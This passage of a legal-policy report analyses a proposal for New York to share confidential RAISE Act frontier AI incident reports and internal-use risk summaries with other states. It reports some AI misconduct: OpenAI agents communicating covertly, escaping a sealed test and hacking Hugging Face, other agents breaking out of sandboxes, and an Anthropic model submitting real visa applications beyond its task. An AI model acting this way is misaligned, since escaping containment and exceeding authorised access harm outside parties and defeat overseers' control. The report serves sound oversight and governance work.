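# Sharing New York's Frontier AI Safety Reports with Other States: The Lawfare Proposal

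## The proposal and the law behind it

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to report serious safety incidents. The largest of these companies must also submit periodic summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. Both kinds of report will go to the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's banking and insurance regulator.

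On 24 September 2026, Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, published a proposal for New York to share these confidential reports with the rest of the country. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argued that the state could do this under existing law, using a platform that financial regulators already have. Keshav Narayan is a Georgetown law student with a master's degree in machine learning and a summer research fellow in US law and policy at the Institute for Law & AI, according to the institute's *Keshav Narayan* profile. The proposal comes from an outside researcher, not from New York or any other state.

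### The problem the article starts from

Narayan writes that some of the most consequential risks from frontier AI may emerge before a model reaches the public. Developers often run more advanced models internally than the ones they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

The article's example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a group of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to get onto the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

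In this incident, a model that nobody outside the company could use or inspect did harm outside the company. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens, and this one took place in a test with the safeguards deliberately turned off, unlike a company's everyday use of its own models. But it was not the only such case. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several in which developers' agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. All of these had an outside victim who could notice and complain. When a failure stays within the developer's own systems, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the developer chose to tell them or was legally required to.

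The public documents that the RAISE Act requires only partly fill this gap. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. But the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so no transparency report is required for a model that only the company's own staff use. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The framework describes the company's procedures, but not what the company found when it applied them to a particular unreleased model. The confidential reports to the state are a more promising source for those findings.

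### The argument and its premises

Narayan's conclusion, that New York could share the reports nationwide without new legislation, needs three things to be true:

1. New York may lawfully send the reports to other state governments.
2. A secure channel between the states already exists.
3. Nothing else in the plan requires a statute.

The article's summary line states the premise about the channel: "An existing financial-regulatory platform could provide a secure channel" for the states to share the reports. The other two premises are inferred from the title, which can be right only if New York has the power to share the reports and no other obstacle needs a legislature to remove it.

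The platform is probably the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the national organisation of state financial regulators, owns and runs for its members. The summary line does not name the platform, but its description fits NMLS well.

"Without new legislation" could mean that New York's legislature need not pass a law before DFS can share the reports, or that no state need pass one, including the states that receive them. The second claim is much harder to defend. Each receiving state has its own law on public access to government records, and an agency there needs some authority to accept the reports and keep them secret. Even if New York had every power it needs, some states might be unable to give it the assurances it would want. The word "nationwide" in the title adds to the difficulty, because the same question then arises for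 every state.

The title also says that New York *could* share the reports, which is a claim about what the law allows. Even if its legal power is clear, DFS may not want to share them, because it depends on companies for candid reports and so has a reason to be careful about who else reads them.

One reason to avoid a statute is time. The RAISE Act will have taken about eighteen months to go from passage to taking effect, and a sharing law that many legislatures had to agree on could take far longer. Few states have a law like the RAISE Act. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, discusses three such laws, in California, New York and Illinois. A state without such a law has no reports of its own, so it would gain the most from New York's.

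The other reason is political. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and announced a task force to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". Sharing reports that New York already collects partly avoids that complaint, because it would impose no new reporting duty on developers. But it would not protect the RAISE Act itself from a challenge, and if a court or Congress set aside the Act's reporting duties, New York would have no reports to share.

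### How the RAISE Act became law

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The case for it was partly economic. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* describes a hypothetical company that spends six months on safety testing while its rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses market share, so it cuts its testing to three months in the next cycle, and testing times keep shrinking. The article argues that minimum standards for every company would remove the pressure to cut corners, and that New York had already done the same for cybersecurity.

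Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, but she wanted it changed. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. The law firm Davis Polk describes the passage of such amendments as a condition of Hochul's approval. In her signing memorandum, Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also promised "a new office to receive these reports", as quoted in the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A bill to amend the Act followed on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March.

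The amendments brought the Act close to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI With Transparency & Reporting Rules* reproduces a statement in which Hochul presented the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The similarity helps the sharing proposal a little, because officials can more easily understand another state's reports if both states use similar terms and thresholds.

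The amendments also made some accounts of the Act outdated. An analysis in the National Law Review, for instance, describes a definition of "frontier model" that expressly includes models made by knowledge distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The definition that takes effect in January does not mention distillation.

### Which models and companies the Act covers

The Act forms Article 44-B of New York's General Business Law. Its opening section, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* reproduces in full, defines the terms. A *foundation model* is an AI model that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement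 learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so further training can take a model over the threshold.

A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The definition includes a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power, so it covers a company from the start of a large enough training run, before the model is finished. "Person" in the Act means individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so it excludes a government that trains its own model.

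A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from escaping the heavier duties by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. Every frontier developer under the Act must report critical safety incidents, the serious events that the Act lists, but only large ones must submit summaries of risk from internal use. New York will therefore have no such summaries from smaller developers to share with other states.

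None of these definitions depends on whether a model has been released. An unreleased research model like the one in the July incident is a frontier model if its training passed the threshold, which is why the Act is relevant to Narayan's problem.

However, the Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in New York State, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A model sold nationwide would be covered because customers in New York will use it. If a company trained a model and used it only internally, all outside New York, it could argue that the Act doesn't apply, even though this is the kind of model that worries Narayan most. The words "in whole or in part" weaken that argument, because a few employees working on or with the model in a New York office might be enough to bring it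 under the Act. It is not known how DFS and the courts will read the phrase, but a narrow reading would leave New York with less to share.

Universities are outside the Act when they are engaged in academic research, and so is Empire AI, a research computing consortium in New York.

### Why a financial regulator runs it

New York sends reports about runaway AI models to DFS, which supervises banks and insurers, whereas California gave the equivalent job to its Office of Emergency Services. The most likely reason New York chose DFS is its record on cybersecurity. DFS already enforces a demanding set of security rules on financial companies, known as Part 500, and the National Law Review says it has a reputation for enforcing them aggressively. The same analysis advises AI developers to expect similar treatment, with detailed document requests and settlements that require a company to change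 how it operates.

That forecast may eventually prove right, but the office that would do the examining is very new. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, three days before Narayan's article appeared. Gilman, previously head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, joined as deputy director to oversee the rollout of the Act.

The office is called DIGIT, short for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust. The Act's definitions do not use this name. They refer only to "an office within the department of financial services" that reports to the department's head, the superintendent, and is responsible for implementing the Act, and Davis Polk described the office as unnamed. DIGIT is almost certainly that office. DFS refers to DIGIT as its own, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce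 RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT registers large developers and will oversee incident reporting, publish annual reports on the safety of frontier models, and recommend changes to the Act. These are the statutory office's functions, and no other body within DFS appears to perform them.

DIGIT will have funding and some enforcement power. Large frontier developers must pay fees to fund the state's oversight, DFS can make rules under the Act, and DIGIT may impose civil penalties for certain violations. The attorney general, Letitia James, can separately sue large developers that fail to submit required reports or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Penalties in these suits can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. James announced a dedicated unit for this work on 17 November.

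The department's place in government matters more to Narayan's proposal than its enforcement record. DFS is a financial regulator, and financial regulators in different states have long supervised the same companies and built shared systems for doing so. New York's decision to house AI oversight in DFS makes it plausible to borrow a financial regulators' platform. An emergency-management agency like California's would have no comparable claim to one.

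It also creates a mismatch, because DFS's usual counterparts elsewhere are banking and insurance departments, and in most states those departments have no responsibility for AI. Officials there might have access to the channel but no particular use for a report about an AI model.

### Where the proposal stands

No report is due yet under the RAISE Act. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, when the reporting duties also begin. Until then New York has no RAISE Act reports to share, and nobody can say how detailed or candid they will be. DFS could use the delay to settle its rules on sharing before the first report arrives, so that developers would know from the start who might read what they send.

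There is no known public response to the proposal from DFS, DIGIT or the governor's office as of early December 2026.

The law may change again. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the Act, which would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop their models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and potentially limit the computing resources that AI companies use. If legislators amend the Act, they could also expressly allow New York to share reports with other states and set the conditions for doing so. Narayan's route is meant to avoid new legislation, but such an amendment would give New York a firmer legal basis for sharing.

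## What New York will receive

DIGIT, the office within DFS that will run the RAISE Act, will receive two kinds of confidential report. A frontier developer files an incident report after a serious incident, in most cases only if someone has died or been injured. A large frontier developer also periodically sends an internal-use summary of its own risk assessments, whether or not an incident has occurred.

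### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition in Public.Law's text of the Act has four limbs. Any one of these events is a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them without authority, and death or bodily injury results (the weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs);
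- harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

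A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

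The Act excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. Destroyed data might count towards the $1 billion because "property" includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

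The catastrophic-risk limb doesn't make clear when a risk "materialises". It could mean when the mass casualties or damage occur, in which case a developer would have nothing to report under this limb until more than fifty people were dead or seriously injured, or the damage passed $1 billion. It could also mean as soon as the model does the dangerous thing, so that any resulting harm would count, however small. The first reading is more natural, because the scale of the harm is part of what makes a risk catastrophic under the Act, but the second would make the limb much more useful as a warning.

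Only the deception limb can apply before anyone suffers harm. If someone steals a frontier model's weights, the developer has nothing to report under the weights limb until the theft leads to a death or an injury, which might happen months later or never. This fits poorly with the legislature's stated purpose. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, opens with findings that justify timely reporting as a way to keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

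### What an incident report contains and when it is due

The reporting rules are in section 1422 of the General Business Law, reproduced on the web page New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). The office must set up a mechanism for incident reports that includes four items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
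4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A company could comply with a half-page report. The list doesn't include the model's name, the cause, an estimate of the damage or anything about the company's response. The fourth item helps with Narayan's purpose because it lets officials identify incidents involving models used inside a company, although the Act doesn't define "internal use".

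The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from delaying its report by putting off a formal conclusion. But an event must meet every element of the definition to count as a critical safety incident. For incidents involving model weights or loss of control, those elements include a death or an injury, so the 72 hours can't start until the company has reason to believe that one occurred. If a company loses control of a model and learns two weeks later that someone was injured as a result, it has 72 hours from the later date.

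There is a shorter deadline for emergencies. Once a developer discovers that an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This authority need not be DFS, and nothing in the provision limits it to agencies in New York. If people in Ohio were in danger, the developer might have to call the police in Ohio. So the most urgent warnings could reach another state directly, and DFS might hear about the incident only afterwards, in the 72-hour report. (The 72-hour duty is "subject to" the emergency one, which might mean that an emergency disclosure replaces the ordinary report. It more likely means that the company must do both.)

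Three days is little time to work out what a model did and why, so first reports will often lack detail and sometimes be wrong. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, but it doesn't have to. If New York shares a first report, it will need to share any corrections too, and it can do that only if the developer sends them.

The reporting mechanism must also be open to the public. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that DFS has said the public will be able to use it once the Act is in effect. An employee, or a company that an AI agent had attacked, could presumably file a report this way. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public.

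### Would the Act have covered the Hugging Face incident?

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, is a good case for checking the definition. The Act was not yet in force, so the question is whether an identical incident in 2027 would require a report, assuming that the research model passed the computing threshold and that the Act applies to it through some connection with New York.

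The provision on model weights almost certainly doesn't apply. It requires access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury, and there is no known death or injury. Hugging Face hosts AI models, so an intruder there might in principle reach some weights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from LawAI, where Narayan was a fellow, describes the damage as a compromise of part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

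The loss-of-control criterion is also not met, for the same reason. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but nobody is known to have been physically harmed.

The agents' actions fit the catastrophic-risk limb quite well, because the Act lists both cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. But nothing public suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the incident would qualify only on the looser reading, under which any harm from the dangerous conduct is enough. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This counts against the looser reading, since the two states define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends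 the RAISE Act*. DFS is free to disagree with California, but a company that had to decide within 72 hours would probably follow California's view.

The deception limb is harder to call, and three parts of it are open to argument:

- **Deception.** The agents got round the isolation that OpenAI had set up, and this subverted one of its controls. But getting round a barrier doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone. It would matter whether the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI's staff or its monitoring systems.
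- **The exception for evaluations.** The incident happened during an evaluation, but the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. As far as is known, it was not trying to find out whether the agents would deceive it, so the exception probably wouldn't apply.
- **Increased catastrophic risk.** Agents that cooperate to leave a sealed environment and attack a stranger's systems are decent evidence of increased risk. OpenAI could reply that it had removed safeguards that would normally be in place.

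Based on the public facts, the Act would probably not have required a report. The argument that it would have depends mostly on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and OpenAI would be the first to judge that.

California has already had this argument about its own law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called its failure to cover the hacks a mistake, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (2026). In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A state can therefore act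 on an incident that its reporting law didn't cover, if it learns of the incident another way. Here, OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and also told the EU's AI Office.

Milder failures are even further from the definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Other states might well want to know that a model will do this when a task goes wrong, but on these facts the episode fits none of the four limbs of the definition, so New York would have no report of it to share.

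### Summaries of risk from internal use

Internal-use summaries have no such threshold of harm. Section 1422 requires each large frontier developer to send the office a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally. Summaries are due every three months by default. The Act doesn't fix a starting date, but if the first period begins on 1 January 2027, the first summaries will arrive around the end of March.

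A developer can ask the office for a different schedule. It must make the request in writing, with written updates as appropriate. The schedule must be reasonable, and the office must agree to it. The Act sets no maximum interval. A developer might propose a summary every six months, or one each time it starts using a more capable model internally. The second could improve on the default, since three months is a long time to wait for news of a new model. But if every developer negotiates its own schedule, officials will find it harder to compare the companies at any one moment.

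The Act doesn't list what a summary must contain. A developer doesn't have to send the assessment, the test results behind it or the names of the models it covers. The rules on public transparency reports are more demanding. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer that releases a model to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. No equivalent list applies to models that a developer does not release.

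The word "any" is another weakness, because a developer that carried out no assessment in a given quarter arguably has nothing to summarise. The main protection against this is the developer's published safety framework, whose account of internal use must cover the risk that a model gets round oversight mechanisms. The developer must follow its framework or face a penalty, so if it commits to monthly assessments, there will be plenty of material for the summaries. A vague framework may produce very little. Because the developer writes the framework, it has considerable control over how much New York learns.

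However, the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban is not limited to public statements, so it should also apply to the summaries. A short summary is lawful, but one that gives a false picture by leaving out the most worrying finding may not be.

New York would probably hear about an incident like the Hugging Face hack through these summaries, if at all. A company whose agents had escaped from a test ought to reassess the risk of running that model internally, and its next summary would have to cover the reassessment. New York might then learn of the problem up to three months late, and the summary would not need to describe the incident itself.

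### What developers must publish anyway

Other states can read the safety frameworks and transparency reports without New York's help, because developers must publish them on their own websites. The table shows the differences.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 72 hours | The office |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | The office |
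| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed at least once a year; material changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | On or before deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |

A smaller developer's transparency report contains only basic product information: the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and the developer's website and a way to get in touch. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. It can publish all this as part of a longer document, such as the system cards that AI companies already issue with new models.

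The framework is broader. It must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how the company secures unreleased model weights, and how it reviews the risks before using a model extensively in-house. An official in another state who receives an internal-use summary would benefit from reading it alongside the company's framework, which shows what the company promised to assess.

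Developers may redact these public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. Developers have less reason to withhold information from the confidential reports, because these are exempt from FOIL, New York's public-records law. They could therefore be more candid in these reports than in anything they publish.

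### Filing, and the penalties for not filing

DIGIT opened its registration portal, the RAISE Portal, in November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register there. The portal is behind a login, and it isn't clear whether developers will also file their confidential reports there. The Act requires a confidential mechanism for internal-use summaries. The mechanism for incident reports must be open to the public, so it can't be entirely behind a developers' login.

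To register, a company files a disclosure statement, and New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists its contents. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three points of contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details. The contacts receive inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities". This may help another state that has questions about a report, although it would have to get the contact details from New York.

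Some incident reports may reach New York as copies of federal ones. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal standard instead, and send the office a copy of each report when it files the report with federal authorities. The copy would follow the federal format, so it might not contain New York's four items.

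The office may soon have federal guidance to designate. In October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms, the White House's AI task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for AI labs to flag incidents. The next day, according to Hoefer, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incident readiness and response. The Act allows the office to designate guidance, so voluntary practices can qualify, but only if they set reporting standards about as strict as New York's 72-hour rule.

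Only large developers face penalties for not reporting, which the attorney general can seek in court. According to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first one. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a lawsuit might worry these companies more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the Act contains no penalty if they don't. The Act also doesn't let private citizens sue over violations.

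The office can impose a separate penalty on developers that fail to register. After notice and a hearing, it can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer goes without a current disclosure statement.

### What happens after a report

Eight days before Narayan's article appeared, Lawfare published a criticism of the laws that require these reports. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) argued that the laws in California, New York and Illinois make developers report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

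This is true of New York's Act. The office must review each incident report from a developer, but the Act doesn't require anyone to find out why the incident happened. Its only record-keeping rule is the five-year rule for redacted text, which doesn't cover incidents. A company could delete the logs of what its model did and still meet every reporting deadline. The closest thing to a duty to investigate is again in the safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promises in its framework to investigate incidents, it must do so, but the Act doesn't require it to make that promise.

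GovAI writes that the Hugging Face incident led to some voluntary investigations, which produced concrete lessons for building safer systems but were too limited in scope to answer other important questions. Such gaps matter more once New York shares its reports with other states. An official in another state who receives a half-page report will want to know whether the same thing could happen there, and New York won't be able to answer if nobody has investigated the incident or kept the evidence.

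The office could close part of this gap itself. It can make rules to implement the Act, and New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) shows that it may consider extra reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". A rule requiring developers to send a follow-up report on the cause of an incident and what they changed would fit those words well. It would also push developers to investigate, since they could hardly write the report otherwise. The office's power to make them preserve evidence is less certain, because keeping records is different from reporting, and the office would have to argue that such a rule was needed to implement the Act. To require an independent outside investigation, it would probably have to ask the legislature.

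## New York's power to send reports to other governments

Under subdivision 5 of section 1422 of the RAISE Act, DIGIT "may transmit" incident reports and internal-use summaries "to other governmental entities" (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). The legality of Narayan's proposal depends mostly on whether that phrase covers other states. It probably does, but the Act doesn't explicitly include them, and one could reasonably argue that the legislature meant only New York's own agencies.

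### What the office may send and what it may weigh

The permission covers both kinds of confidential report. For incidents, it applies to "reports of critical safety incidents" regardless of who wrote them, so DIGIT could also share a report from a member of the public, or the copy of a federal report that a developer files instead of a New York one.

The clause doesn't mention other material DIGIT might hold, such as its own analysis of an incident or a developer's answers to follow-up questions. The Act doesn't expressly forbid sharing this material, but DIGIT would need to find authority to do so elsewhere. As a result, another state might get a half-page incident report without the correspondence that explains it.

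The clause gives five factors for the office to consider:

- the severity of the incident;
- potential ongoing risks;
- legal or regulatory obligations;
- the need to coordinate with other governmental agencies or other entities;
- the availability of information.

These factors are listed "without limitation", so DIGIT can consider others. The last factor is unclear. It might refer to whether the recipient could get the information some other way, which would favour sending reports to states without a reporting law, or to whether DIGIT knows enough about an incident for the report to be worth sending.

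Under a separate paragraph, DIGIT "may consider, at its discretion" any risks that sharing poses to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. An internal-use summary could easily raise several of these at once. For example, a description of how an unreleased model got around a security control could give rival companies information about the model and help hackers get around the same control.

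But DIGIT doesn't have to weigh any of these risks. A developer that challenged a transfer in court probably couldn't win just by showing that DIGIT had ignored its trade secrets. It would have to show, for example, that the decision had no rational basis. The clause also doesn't require DIGIT to warn the developer, ask for its consent or get a promise of secrecy from the recipient.

### Does the phrase include other states?

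The New York State Senate's copy of the amending bill shows that the Act defines sixteen terms, including "person", "property" and "office", but not "governmental entity". A court would therefore probably start from the term's ordinary meaning, which includes an Ohio state agency.

Other parts of the Act support this broad reading. The legislature usually said so when it wanted to confine a provision to New York. For example, the Act applies to models in "New York State", and the exception for universities covers those "in New York State", but the sharing clause has no such words.

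The definition of "person", which ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", also gives slight support for reading "governmental" to include bodies outside New York. If the word covered only New York bodies, an Ohio agency would count as nongovernmental and could be a frontier developer under the Act if it trained a large enough model. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that.

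A stronger objection to the narrow reading concerns the federal government. If the phrase covers only New York bodies, the clause doesn't let DIGIT send a report to any federal agency, even a report about a model that can help build a biological weapon. That would be strange in an Act that lets the office consider national security when it transmits reports. If the phrase includes federal agencies, nothing in its wording excludes other states.

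The clause's origin points the same way. Much of section 1422 repeats California's SB 53 word for word, as part of the harmonisation with existing rules that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes. The sharing clause is different. California lists the permitted recipients, while New York's clause has the general phrase "other governmental entities" and adds internal-use summaries to what the office may send. When legislators copy a text and change a few words, courts tend to assume that they meant something by it. (A sceptic could reply that the phrase is only shorthand for California's list.)

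### The case for a narrower reading

One argument against including other states comes from FOIL, New York's public-records law, which applies to agencies. The definition of "agency" in the New York State Senate's *Section 86 Definitions* lists various state and municipal bodies and ends with any "other governmental entity performing a governmental or proprietary function for the state" or its municipalities. In FOIL, then, "governmental entity" refers to New York bodies.

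The RAISE Act's sharing clause uses almost the same phrase, exempting any report that the office sends to "another governmental entity" from disclosure under FOIL. The exemption makes no difference to an agency in Ohio, because FOIL never applied to it. So the legislature seems to have been thinking of recipients that FOIL does cover, such as the attorney general or the state police, which would mean the clause is about circulating reports within New York's government.

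The argument is good, but FOIL's limit to New York comes from the words after "governmental entity", which are "performing a governmental or proprietary function for the state". The New York State Senate's *Section 92 Definitions*, from a neighbouring law on personal information, likewise refers to "any other governmental entity" and then adds that the entity must act "for the state of New York". If "governmental entity" alone meant New York bodies, neither law would need the extra words. The FOIL exemption shows that the legislature considered New York recipients, but not that it excluded others, since the exemption would still be useful on the broad reading because some recipients will be New York agencies.

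The insurance law that DFS already administers provides a second argument. The New York State Senate's *Section 110 Cooperation with other regulatory agencies* (2023) allows the head of DFS to share confidential documents with "other local, state, federal, and international regulatory agencies". The legislature evidently names other states when it wants DFS to share with them. It has also kept this list up to date. By August 2023, it had added local agencies and trade secrets, which the earlier version in LegalFix's *110* (2019) did not mention.

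The 2019 version also required the recipient to have the authority to keep a document confidential, and to agree to do so, before DFS could share it. The current text still places a condition on the recipient, as CounselStack's *§ 110. Cooperation with other regulatory agencies* shows. The RAISE Act's clause places no condition on the recipient. It would be odd for the legislature to protect an insurer's secrets this carefully and then let an AI developer's secrets go to any government in the country without any promise. One explanation is that the legislature expected the reports to stay inside New York, where the FOIL exemption would protect them.

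This seems a more serious objection than the one from FOIL's definitions. The best answer is that the clause was modelled on California's, not on the insurance law. California expressly lets its officials send incident reports to the federal government and doesn't require them to get a promise of secrecy first. So the lack of such a condition in New York's clause doesn't show that every recipient must be in the same state.

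DFS can't avoid the problem by using its power under the insurance law, because that power exists to help the superintendent carry out duties under the insurance chapter, and the RAISE Act is in the General Business Law.

Foreign governments are also governmental entities, so the broad reading would let a state office send reports on unreleased American models to any country. A judge might therefore look for a limit, although the obvious safeguard is that DIGIT can refuse on national security grounds.

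The broad reading is more likely to be right. It fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and under the narrow reading it is hard to see how DIGIT could share anything with Washington. But the clause isn't yet in force and no court has considered it, and New York's courts usually decide for themselves what a statute means when the question is purely about wording. DFS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its interpretation before it sends anything, and legislators could remove it by adding a one-line definition to the proposed second version of the Act.

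### Standing arrangements or separate decisions

If the phrase does include other states, DIGIT could decide which states should see each report as it arrives. Or it could decide once to send every report to every state that wants to take part.

Deciding separately whether to send each report fits the text better than forwarding every report automatically. Severity and ongoing risk depend on the particular report, and an office that forwards everything automatically doesn't consider them. The clause also leaves transmission to the office's discretion, and a developer could argue that an office that has committed to sending everything is no longer using that discretion.

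But the clause doesn't require a written decision on each report. It refers to "reports" and "entities" in the plural, and the factors it lists are only examples. DIGIT could reasonably conclude that a whole class of incidents, such as deaths after the theft of a model's weights, is serious enough for every state to know about.

The difference may not matter much in practice, because there will be few reports. The threshold for a critical safety incident is so high that years could pass without one. If ten companies registered and each sent a summary every three months, DIGIT would receive forty summaries a year. An official could read each one, check it against the factors and decide whether to send it.

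DIGIT could therefore share reports with a named group of states by default, with an official deciding each time whether to hold the report back or leave some states out. This would give the recipients something close to a standing arrangement. DIGIT would need to take more care with the summaries than with the incident reports, because the Act separately requires it to take reasonable precautions over who can see the summaries.

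DFS also has a model for agreements with other regulators. *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 302*, as published by Public.Law, lets the superintendent join a supervisory college, a group of regulators that oversee the same insurer or its affiliates, and sign agreements on how they will cooperate. The RAISE Act doesn't provide for such agreements, but DIGIT may refuse to send a report, so it can presumably withhold one until the other state signs an agreement. That agreement could include the promise of confidentiality that the sharing clause leaves out.

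### What "sharing plans and protocols" means

Section 1429, which gives the office its rulemaking power, seems at first to support sharing. Its text, as given in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), has two sentences. The first lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The second lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", with "sharing plans and protocols" as one example.

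Those four words probably don't give DIGIT permission to draw up plans for sharing reports with other states. The examples in the rest of the sentence are of requirements to report or publish information, which the office would presumably impose on developers. The other two examples are information about an incident after it has happened and the transmission of safety frameworks to the office, both of which would come from a developer.

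The phrase more likely means one of two things:

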